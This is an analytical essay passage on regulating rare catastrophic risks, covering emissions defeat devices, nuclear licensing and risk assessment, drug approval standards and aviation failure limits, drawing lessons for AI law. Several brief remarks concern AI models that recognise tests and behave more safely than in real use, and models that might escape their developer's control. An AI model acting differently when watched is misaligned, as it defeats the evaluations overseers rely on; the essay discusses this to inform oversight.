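A rule about AI testing would be easy to satisfy without improving safety. If a law required a model to refuse every prompt in a published list of 520, a developer could train the model on those prompts and leave it just as likely to answer reworded versions. Rules that require internal procedures have a similar weakness. Krawiec reviewed American laws that reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme, and found little evidence that these programmes prevent misconduct and growing evidence that they may largely be for show.

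Volkswagen's diesel cars had to meet a numerical limit on nitrogen oxides. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that the cars' software detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. The cars had passed the test, but American law also had a broader ban on "defeat devices", equipment that weakens pollution controls in normal driving, and the agency used that ban against the company.

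An AI law could likewise require a specific test and also prohibit developers from making a model behave more safely in tests than in use. This ban would be harder to enforce than the one Volkswagen broke, because some models learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. An official would have to work out whether the developer had caused the difference or had failed to notice it.

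## How does nuclear law judge a reactor safe when serious accidents are rare?

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a commercial reactor may run only if the regulator finds that it will "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define adequate protection, leaving the phrase as open-ended as "reasonable care". It had little experience to draw on, because the country's first full-scale commercial nuclear plant did not open until 1957.

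The phrase still has no numerical definition. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can decide case by case what the phrase requires, and according to an article from the American Nuclear Society, neither the courts nor the NRC have thought numerical criteria practical. Yet the NRC has refused licences and shut down plants when nobody had been hurt. It could do so because regulators had spent decades turning the phrase into requirements that an engineer can check.

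### From "adequate protection" to 2,200 degrees

An applicant for a licence must submit a safety analysis that describes the plant and how it would behave in an accident. Government engineers question the analysis, and the plant can't run until they are satisfied.

US regulators judge a reactor's safety partly against the General Design Criteria, a set of requirements dating from 1971. Criterion 35, for example, requires a system that provides "abundant" emergency cooling for the reactor core. "Abundant" is no more precise than "adequate", and the D.C. Circuit (1975), a federal appeals court, described the criteria as "engineering goals rather than precise tests".

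More detailed regulations set the tests. For example, if a cooling pipe breaks, the metal tubes that hold the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Much above that temperature, the metal reacts quickly with steam, which releases more heat and makes the tubes brittle. Researchers learned this by heating tubes in laboratories, without needing a reactor meltdown.

Regulators also drew up a list of accidents, called design-basis accidents, that each plant must withstand. They include a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe and the ejection of a control rod, which normally slows the nuclear reaction. The designer must use cautious assumptions, usually including that one piece of safety equipment fails at the same time.

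The list came from engineering judgement. According to the NRC's 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the main definitions in the older regulations didn't explain what a "design basis event" was or how to choose one. Reviewers relied on examples in the agency's manual. This worked for large water-cooled reactors similar to those already running, but less well for new designs.

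The agency added requirements as it learned about other dangers. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown system at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed twice within a week, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. Nobody was hurt, but the next year the NRC required extra protection against that kind of failure.

### Can the regulator consider cost?

In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule for ordering safety improvements at plants it had already licensed. With some exceptions, the agency would order only improvements that substantially increased safety and justified their cost. It also planned to weigh costs whenever it reconsidered how much protection was adequate. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued.

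The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The court acknowledged that adequate protection "is not a self-defining concept", so the NRC had to decide which measures that standard required. But the agency could not consider cost when setting the standard or applying it to a particular plant, "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty". Adequate protection did not mean zero risk. Once a plant met the standard, the NRC could order further improvements and consider their cost, but it did not have to order any.

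Suppose a flood wall at a nuclear plant would cost $20 million and prevent $10 million of expected harm. If the plant can't provide adequate protection without the wall, the owner must build it or close the plant. If the plant is already adequately safe, the wall fails the cost test because it costs more than the harm it would prevent. The result depends on what the NRC counts as adequate protection, and the court did not set a numerical threshold. According to the NRC, it issued a clearer rule in 1988 that excluded costs from decisions about adequate protection, and the courts upheld it.

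The NRC can change its view of what adequate protection requires. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, it decided that adequate protection required American plants to have portable pumps and generators. In 2015 it declined to require filters on the emergency vents of plants similar to Fukushima's, after its staff found that the extra safety would be too small to justify a new rule.

### How to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened

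Checking a plant against a list of accidents can show that it would survive a broken pipe, but not how likely it is to suffer something worse. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to work out that likelihood. They break a rare accident into a series of more common failures, estimate how often each failure happens, and multiply the estimates.

Take a reactor that loses its outside power supply once every ten years on average. Its fuel keeps producing heat even after the reactor shuts down, so something must keep pumping water through the core. The plant has two emergency cooling systems, either of which is enough, and each fails once in every 100 attempts to use it. An event tree follows each possible sequence:

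| System A | System B | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | not needed | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | core stays cool |
| fails | works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00099 | core stays cool |
| fails | fails | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 | core damage |

Engineers can estimate a rate of one case of core damage per 100,000 years without watching a reactor for that long, because they can use data on more common events. Power cuts happen often enough to count, and plant staff regularly test emergency pumps. If similar pumps failed in 100 of 10,000 tests, engineers can reasonably estimate that a pump will fail one time in 100.

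A full assessment repeats this for pipe breaks, fires, floods and other starting events, then adds up the frequencies of all sequences that end in core damage to get the plant's core damage frequency. Later stages estimate whether the containment building would hold and how much radiation would reach people outside.

The multiplication is valid only if the two cooling systems fail independently. Suppose instead that 10% of each system's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a technician who makes the same mistake on each. The chance of losing both systems is then:

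*0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.00108*

The core damage frequency rises to about one in 9,300 per year, almost 11 times the original estimate. A third identical system would make core damage 100 times rarer if the systems failed independently, but it would barely help if the same flood could disable all three.

In 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment, including systems meant to back each other up. Operators cooled the core by other means.

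Engineers can use past failures to estimate the effect of shared causes, and they can reduce that effect by using different types of pump or putting the pumps in separate rooms. But they can't include a cause in their estimate if nobody has thought of it.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first large study of this kind. It examined two American plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites.

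A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the study used a sound method but greatly understated the uncertainty of its results. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed. They believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

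The accident was evidence against the study's overall estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). American power reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years by then, so if the estimate was right, the chance of a meltdown so soon was at most about 2.5%. But the study had ranked the dangers well, finding that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than a break in a huge pipe, which had been the main focus of licensing. After the accident, regulators took the method more seriously.

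### How safe is safe enough?

Under safety goals the NRC adopted in 1986, the possibility of an accident at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. At the time, about one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year and about one in 500 died of cancer, so the goals limit the added risk to roughly one in 2 million per year for prompt death and one in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

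Analysts often use a simpler benchmark, a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per year. A plant at that frequency meets the cancer goal if core damage would give the average neighbour at most a 2% chance of fatal cancer, because 0.0001 × 0.02 is one in 500,000.

The NRC adopted the goals as a policy statement to guide its regulations. They are not legally binding, so a plant that misses one has not broken the law for that reason alone. Meeting them does not entitle an applicant to a licence either.

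Britain also has numerical guidelines for accidents, which are not themselves legal limits. Inspectors use an upper level, which a plant should not exceed, and a much lower one, below which they usually stop pressing for improvements.

| | United States | Britain, upper level | Britain, lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of death to someone near the plant | 1 in 2 million (prompt death); 1 in 500,000 (cancer) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
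| Yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people | no separate goal | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The British figures for 100 deaths and the proposed limit for industrial accidents that kill 50 both take account of how many people one accident might kill. The binding duty is the "reasonably practicable" test from the 1949 mining case. It requires a plant whose risk falls between the two levels to keep adding safeguards until the cost of adding more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

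In Britain, a reactor operator, like other employers, has to justify leaving out a safety improvement of doubtful value. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to justify ordering one, unless it is needed for adequate protection or to meet an existing requirement.

### Do the predictions match the record?

Power reactors around the world have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. In that time there have been three severe core-damage accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down. If every reactor had the same core damage frequency and accidents were independent, the chance of seeing at least three would be:

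| Core damage frequency per year | Expected accidents | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the usual American benchmark) | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 (Reactor Safety Study) | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 (American utilities' target for new designs) | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The record is consistent with the benchmark, but not with a claim that the world's reactors have on average been ten times safer. Because there have been only three accidents, the 95% range for the true frequency is wide, from about one in 2,300 to one in 32,000. The count also depends on what qualifies as core damage. Including smaller accidents, such as the partial fuel melt at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, makes the record look worse.

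Defenders of the predictions reply that the world's reactors differ too much for their accident records to be combined. The Chernobyl reactor could surge in power when its cooling water turned to steam, and it had no containment building of the kind used in the West. Operators have also improved their plants after each accident, so the historical record may overstate the danger from a reactor running today.

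Critics can answer that many of those improvements addressed causes that earlier analyses had missed or underrated, and that the cause of the next accident may also be missing from the analysis. Fukushima's owner had prepared for a tsunami about 6 metres high, but the one that hit was about 14 metres. It flooded the emergency generators for several reactors at once, while risk assessments had usually considered one reactor at a time.

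Both arguments have merit. The predictions are more reliable for comparing two pump designs, where engineers have plenty of failure data, than for ruling out an accident that no one anticipated. Regulators therefore require backup systems and a containment building even when the calculated risk is low.

### The American rules are changing

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. It called for faster licensing and for safety reviews that focus on "credible, realistic risks".

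In March 2026 the NRC (2026) announced Part 53, its first new framework for licensing reactors since 1989. Companies may still use the older routes, which the agency built around water-cooled reactors. According to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, Part 53 is open to any design and gives risk assessment a central role instead of a supporting one.

According to the NRC's *Part 53* page, the new licensing route drops the requirement to assume that any one safety component might fail, because it ignored how much each component mattered to overall safety. Applicants instead assess the whole plant's risk, include several layers of defence and monitor performance.

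Part 53 still does not set an acceptable level of risk. Applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, and the targets must be "acceptable to" the NRC and "provide an appropriate level of safety" (eCFR, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*). The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, complains in its analysis *Part 53* that the rule gives applicants flexibility but no clear definition of "safe enough". Applicants using Part 53 therefore have to persuade the regulator, as applicants did under the 1954 Act.

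The NRC proposed broader changes in a 553-page document in July 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The proposal would finally define "design basis event", and draft guidance would sort events partly by how often they are likely to begin. Rarer events would get less demanding analysis, and some that no regulation specifically mentions could be excluded as not credible. Applicants could also depart from the General Design Criteria without requesting an exemption. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion.

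Sorting events by frequency makes the rules clearer and should save engineers from spending years on very unlikely accidents. But a mistaken frequency estimate would then do more damage, because it could remove any requirement to prepare for the event. The agency would keep its existing rules on some rare events, such as a complete loss of alternating-current power.

Two smaller changes followed. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants use evidence from reactors that the Energy or War Department has already authorised. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). In November the agency announced that its independent committee of safety experts would concentrate on new or safety-significant issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee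 Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

### Why the NRC can act before an accident

The NRC can enforce a vague duty partly because the physics of reactors is well understood. Hot metal reacts with steam in a laboratory furnace much as it does in a reactor, whereas some AI models can distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each. Engineers use records of failed pumps, stuck valves and power cuts to estimate the parts of an accident that physics alone can't predict.

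The applicant also has to supply the evidence, and it can't run the reactor without a licence. In January 2022 the NRC refused a licence to Oklo, which wanted to build a small reactor in Idaho, because the company had not provided enough information about possible accidents and the equipment meant to deal with them. Unlike OSHA, which had to prove that benzene posed a significant risk, the NRC didn't have to prove that the reactor was dangerous.

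Once a plant is running, resident inspectors work at the site and can watch tests, read maintenance records and enter the control room. The NRC can suspend a licence or order a shutdown, immediately if necessary. In March 1987 it ordered Peach Bottom, one of the plants in the Reactor Safety Study, to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. No accident had happened, but the plant stayed closed for two years.

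These powers work only if officials are willing to use them. In late 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut the plant by December 31 for an inspection. The owner wanted to wait until its planned refuelling in the spring, and the agency let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to spare the owner expense, which the agency's chairman disputed.

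## How does drug law set a standard of proof before a drug is sold?

American drug companies, like reactor operators, need a regulator's permission in advance. The U.S. Code (2020) bars anyone from putting a new drug on the interstate market unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. It can be hard to tell whether a drug is safe, but the FDA can stop an unapproved drug without proving that it is dangerous. It only has to show that the drug has no approval, which is easy to check.

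### From false labels to proof of safety

The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, punished false labels. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that it covered only false statements about what was in the bottle, so a seller could keep selling "Dr. Johnson's Cure for Cancer". Congress then banned false claims of a cure, but only if the seller intended to defraud.

*FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a history by the FDA historian Junod, describes how hard it was to prove that a seller intended to defraud. In the mid-1930s the FDA seized Banbar, which was sold as a cure for diabetes and made from ingredients such as milk sugar and horsetail. The seller produced letters from grateful customers. Officials matched some of them with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale.

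In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. Selling a toxic drug was not illegal, as Ballentine (1981) explains in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The agency could not have seized it if the label had said "solution".

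The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, based on "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable". Congress left others to decide which tests qualified. But the FDA had only 60 days to respond, or 180 if it extended the deadline, and the company could start selling if the FDA did not respond in time.

### Thalidomide and the burden of proof

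In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was too thin and kept asking for more, until doctors abroad discovered in 1961 that the drug caused birth defects. The company had meanwhile sent samples to thousands of American doctors, who gave them to patients without saying that the drug was experimental. According to Junod, more than a dozen American babies were affected.

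In 1962 Congress replaced approval by default with explicit FDA approval, and required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that their drugs worked. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the FDA can refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe, if tests fail to show that it is safe, or if there is "insufficient information" to tell. A lack of evidence therefore counts against the company, whereas in the benzene case it counted against the regulator.

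Every drug has adverse effects, so the FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the use on its label. It may therefore accept a side effect in a cancer drug that it would not accept in a headache pill.

### Did the law wait for the test?

Congress defined "substantial evidence" as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", but did not define "adequate" or "well-controlled". The phrase came from a last-minute compromise, and Junod writes that the drug industry did not understand what it had agreed to. A government lawyer, however, remarked that the wording gave officials "all kinds of power".

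The basic method, the randomized trial, already existed. In a British trial published in 1948, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill tested streptomycin against tuberculosis. There was too little of the drug for everyone, so he randomly chose which patients received it. This stopped doctors from picking the healthier patients for the new treatment, and comparing the two groups showed that the drug worked.

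Few drug companies had followed his example by 1962. One expert estimated in 1951 that 45% of clinical trials had no control group, a set of comparable patients who do not get the treatment. Some companies handed out samples and sent the FDA letters from doctors who said their patients had done fine. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, told the FDA writer Linda Bren that most people did not know how to run a controlled trial when the law first required one.

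The FDA had to work out the details of the standard while enforcing the law. It hired the National Academy of Sciences to review the drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone, and 30 expert panels rated the evidence that each drug worked. Courts blocked the agency's first attempts to remove the drugs that failed, and it faced a formal hearing on every one. So it wrote rules, in force from 1970, that defined a well-controlled study and denied a hearing to any company without positive results from at least two such studies. The courts upheld this approach, and the FDA eventually removed more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and drug combinations.

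Researchers invented the test before the law required companies to use it, and the law then helped improve it. This is somewhat encouraging for people who want to regulate AI before its tests are mature. But Hill could count how many of his patients recovered, and Congress knew in 1962 that such a comparison was possible. A law can fund better proxy tests of AI models, but it can't supply a record of catastrophes to check them against.

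### How much proof is one trial?

For decades the FDA usually wanted two successful trials. According to Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*, the agency's leaders announced in February 2026 that the new default would be one trial plus confirmatory evidence, which Congress had allowed since 1997.

By the usual statistical test, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck, or one in 40. Its chance of passing two independent trials is one in 1,600. How many useless drugs get through also depends on how many were useless to begin with. Let *q* be the share of drugs entering trials that work, *a* the chance that a useless drug passes a trial, and *b* the chance that a working drug passes. After *k* trials, the share of successful drugs that are useless is:

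*(1 − q)a^k / [(1 − q)a^k + qb^k]*

If working drugs pass 90% of the time, the results are:

| Share of drugs entering trials that work | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 35% | 1.4% |

One trial may therefore be enough when scientists already have good reason to expect a drug to work, but not when the drug is unlikely to work. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, says the agency may require a stricter statistical test in the second case. The agency also expects a company with only one trial to have either highly persuasive results or strong supporting evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. But the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills argues that the agency should apply consistent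 standards instead of choosing them on "political, personal and scientific whims".

### Proxy tests in medicine

Drug trials also use proxies. The FDA approved the first statin in 1987 because it lowered cholesterol, without waiting to see whether patients had fewer heart attacks. Later trials showed that statins do prevent heart attacks.

Fewer irregular heartbeats proved to be another bad proxy for survival. Heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In a trial of two such drugs, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. Researchers discovered that the drugs raised the death rate because they could count the deaths in both groups.

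### Permission in stages

A company must first test a new drug in the laboratory and in animals, then apply to the FDA to begin human trials. If the agency doesn't object within 30 days, the company can start the first trial, with a few dozen volunteers. A company could once start selling a drug on the same basis, but it now needs the FDA's explicit approval.

Human testing normally has three phases. The success rates below cover 2014 to 2021 and come from the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026), a report funded by a biotechnology industry group.

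| Phase | People in the trial | Main purpose | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | usually 20 to 80 | find side effects and a tolerable dose | 63% |
| 2 | up to a few hundred | see whether the drug works | 31% |
| 3 | several hundred to several thousand | weigh benefits against risks | 58% |

Multiplying the three rates shows that about 11% of drugs that enter phase 1 reach an application for approval, so most drugs are dropped before the FDA decides whether they can go on sale. Over the past decade, the agency approved roughly 560 novel drugs and sent 157 letters turning down applications as submitted, according to the American Action Forum's *Novel Drug and Biologic Development*.

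After approval, companies must report adverse reactions. Under the U.S. Congress's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), as later amended, the FDA can withdraw a drug if new evidence means that it "is not shown to be safe". So the company's burden of proof continues after the drug goes on sale.

Testing a drug in stages limits how many people it can hurt before anyone notices the harm. AI developers can copy this to some extent, as Anthropic did when it restricted the release of Mythos. A small group of vetted users is less likely to include a terrorist. But restricting access does much less to contain a model that escapes its developer's control, because the damage it could do doesn't depend on how many users it had.

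### Stopping a trial before anyone is hurt

The FDA can block a proposed trial or suspend one that has begun by issuing a clinical hold, even if nobody has been injured. One ground is that volunteers face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", according to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*. Another is that the company has not provided enough information to assess the risk.

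The FDA has kept the "unreasonable and significant" test open-ended. When it wrote the regulations, it explained in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that a problem missing from its list could still justify a hold if it put volunteers at unreasonable risk. Reviewers learn from experience what to look for. For example, if a drug could cause a sudden reaction, they may object to a plan to give every volunteer a first dose at the same time. In a 2006 London trial, six men received a new drug within a short time of one another, and all six ended up in intensive care.

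An official can impose a hold by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. The trial can't resume until the agency agrees. Under the final version of SB 1047, by contrast, California's Attorney General would have needed to persuade a judge before stopping the release of an AI model.

The FDA uses this power regularly. In fiscal 2013, its drug centre received 1,410 new applications to begin human trials and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. More than half of the held applications became active within a year. In fiscal 2022 the centre imposed 380 holds, the most in 12 years, according to the Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*. That total is not directly comparable with the 2013 figure, which covers only new applications.

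### Drugs for disasters that nobody can stage

A company with a treatment for smallpox can't infect volunteers to see whether it saves them, and there are no natural cases left to treat. Since 2002, the FDA's Animal Rule has allowed it to approve drugs for lethal biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agents on the basis of animal studies when human trials of effectiveness would be unethical or impractical. The rule has four main conditions:

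- scientists understand reasonably well how the agent causes harm and how the drug prevents it;
- the drug works in more than one species expected to respond as humans would, or in one species that scientists understand especially well;
- the animal studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people need, usually survival;
- data from animals and humans allow the company to choose an effective human dose.

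The company must still test the drug's safety in people. If an emergency later makes it possible to study whether the drug works in people, the company must run that study.

In 2018 the FDA approved tecovirimat for smallpox under this rule. Researchers had infected monkeys and rabbits with related viruses. More than 90% of the animals treated at effective doses survived, while most of the untreated ones died. The company tested the drug's safety in 359 healthy volunteers.

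A later mpox outbreak allowed a partial check of the animal results, since the monkeys had received the mpox virus. In 2024, researchers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo reported that tecovirimat did not heal mpox patients' lesions any faster than a placebo. This is a reason to doubt how well the animal results predict human ones, even for a drug that met all four conditions. It doesn't prove that the drug would fail against smallpox, because the monkeys had a much deadlier infection than the patients, and too few patients died in either group for the trial to show much about survival.

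The Animal Rule is the closest that drug law comes to judging performance in a catastrophe before one occurs. AI testers also rely on substitutes, but they would find the first condition the hardest to meet, because biologists understand how smallpox kills better than anyone understands how a frontier model might come to evade its developer. An AI model that a regulator wrongly approved could also cause a disaster itself, whereas if tecovirimat doesn't work, patients lose a treatment in a disaster that something else caused.

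### Side effects too rare for a trial

A trial of a few thousand people will usually miss a side effect that affects one patient in 20,000. For example, about 2,500 people took the diabetes drug troglitazone (Rezulin) in trials before the FDA approved it in 1997, and none suffered liver failure. By the *3/n* bound, that result could rule out only a rate above about one in 800.

The manufacturer withdrew the drug in March 2000, at the FDA's request. Roughly 1.9 million Americans had taken it, and the agency had received about 90 reports of liver failure, or one for every 21,000 users. The true rate was probably higher, because doctors don't report every case. At the reported rate, trials of 2,500 people would have had about an 11% chance of including at least one case.

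Yet blood tests in the trials had shown signs of liver damage in about 2% of the people who took troglitazone, roughly three times the rate among those on a placebo. Britain's distributor stopped selling the drug in December 1997, after reports of liver failure, but it stayed on sale in the United States for more than two years longer. Post-sale monitoring revealed the danger only after patients had died. Finding a danger that late may be tolerable when a side effect harms people one at a time, but a single AI catastrophe could kill more people than troglitazone did.

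### The cost of waiting

The Reagan-Udall Foundation puts the average time from the first human trial to an application for approval at nine years, and the cost of bringing a treatment to market, including failures, at over $2 billion. During those years, patients who might have benefited go without the drug. Critics complained of a "drug lag" in the 1970s, and in the 1980s AIDS patients demanded drugs that were still in trials. In 1987 the FDA created a programme that let some seriously ill patients take experimental drugs outside the usual trials. But it refused to open trials to everyone, because that would have made it harder to learn whether the drugs worked.

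Suppose a new drug would save 5,000 lives a year if it works as hoped. Another year of trials would then mean 5,000 deaths the drug could have prevented. If the extra year has a 10% chance of revealing a fatal side effect, the delay is worthwhile only if that side effect would otherwise kill more than 50,000 people. Officials may still prefer to wait, because the public can identify someone whom a drug killed more easily than someone who died for lack of one.

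Clinical holds can also make companies overcautious. Participants in the Reagan-Udall Foundation's 2026 meeting said that companies submit more data than the FDA requires because they fear a hold, which can frighten investors. Some run their first trials in Australia, where an ethics committee reviews the science and companies need only notify the national regulator. In June 2026 the US health department promised to reduce "unnecessary delays, redundant requirements, and regulatory ambiguity", as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026). The FDA has since started a pilot programme to speed up applications for human trials.

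Long trials are useful in medicine partly because patients will take the same molecule that passed phase 3. An AI developer would probably replace its model long before a nine-year programme of trials ended.

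## How does aviation law enforce a failure limit that no test can measure?

An airliner can't carry paying passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved its design. The manufacturer has to supply the evidence, as a drug company does for a new drug. But a drug company can give its product to patients and count how many recover, while an aircraft manufacturer has to show that certain failures will almost never happen.

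The main rule for the systems on large aircraft, such as flight controls and electrical power, is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. For decades it required any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable". The current text, in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), applies the same words to any "catastrophic failure condition", meaning one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The rule allows less serious failures to happen more often.

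| Type of failure | Typical effect | How rare it must be | Guideline per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | "remote" | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | "extremely remote" | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | multiple deaths | "extremely improbable" | 1 in 1 billion |

The regulation defines an extremely improbable failure only in words, as one that nobody expects to occur during the whole working life of all aircraft of that type. The figures come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document without the force of law. The guidance counts two deaths as "multiple", so a catastrophe in aviation can be far smaller than one under SB 53.

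### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators derived the figure in the 1960s and 1970s, when they were certifying Concorde. They reasoned in three steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours.
3. An aircraft had no more than 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic, so each could have a hundredth of that total.

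*(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000*

Only the first number was close to an observation. The FAA describes the second as a rough estimate. The third is a convention, which the British adopted because adding up the risk of every hazard was "onerous and somewhat impractical". If an aircraft had 1,000 such possible failures, each as likely as the limit allows, its systems alone would cause one severe accident per million hours, which was the rate for all causes combined when the British started.

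The figure also doesn't exactly match the legal definition. If an airline fleet has 5,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 60,000 hours, a failure with a one in a billion chance per hour has about a 26% chance of happening at least once. The guidance therefore treats the figure as an aid to engineering judgement. A manufacturer can meet the figure and still fail the rule if experience suggests the failure can occur.

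The FAA has kept the British numbers because aircraft designed with them have had an acceptable safety record. An AI regulator could also choose a limit by convention, but it would have no such record to judge the choice by.

### Working out the rate from the parts

Flight tests of a new airliner usually last a few thousand hours. The *3/n* bound implies that ten aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 34,000 years without a catastrophic failure to show that the rate of such failures is below one in a billion per hour.

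Engineers instead list what each system does and ask what would happen if it failed. For the most serious failures, they usually draw a fault tree, which starts with the disaster and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it.

In 1991 a thrust reverser, which slows an aircraft after landing, deployed in mid-air on a Lauda Air Boeing 767. The aircraft crashed, killing all 223 people on board. Imagine a simplified design in which a reverser can deploy in flight only if a valve opens by mistake and a lock has already broken. The valve opens by mistake once per million hours. The lock also breaks once per million hours, but nobody notices until a mechanic checks it. The result depends on how often that happens:

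| Time between checks | Chance that the lock is already broken, at most | Chance of deployment per flight hour, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 10,000 hours | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |

The manufacturer would therefore have to make the 1,000-hour check a mandatory part of the aircraft's maintenance. An inspector can easily find out whether an airline checked the lock on time, even though they can't observe a probability of one in a billion.

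Like a reactor's risk assessment, this calculation relies on failures being independent and the list of causes being complete. So the FAA also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, cause a catastrophe. If one event, such as a fire, could disable two parts together, losing both counts as a single failure. This requirement needs no failure data, so it is useful when the data are poor. In its 2022 proposal for the current rule, the FAA admitted that it had "inadvertently removed" the requirement from section 25.1309 in 1970. It kept the principle in its guidance and in separate rules for flight controls and, later, engines, and restored it to the main rule in 2024.

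An AI law could similarly forbid a developer from relying on only one safeguard against a catastrophe. Officials could switch off each safeguard in turn and have testers attack the rest. This would expose a developer whose other safeguards were useless, but it wouldn't show how often a determined attacker could defeat all of them. Aviation's calculations mostly avoid that problem because the guidance leaves out sabotage.

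### Why software has no failure rate

A programming mistake is present from the first flight and causes a failure only when a particular input arrives. Because software doesn't wear out, engineers can't estimate its failure rate from records of worn-out parts. Butler and Finelli of NASA examined three ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

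The first was to test the finished program. For software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a tester running ten copies continuously would wait an average of about 114,000 years to see one failure.

The second approach was to fix bugs and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had fixed one bug and on less than 0.1% after they had fixed six. If that trend continued, they would need to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to show up.

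The third was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program through a million test cases, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli showed that testers could run a system for 100 years without seeing a shared failure, even if the true rate was 1,000 times the predicted one.

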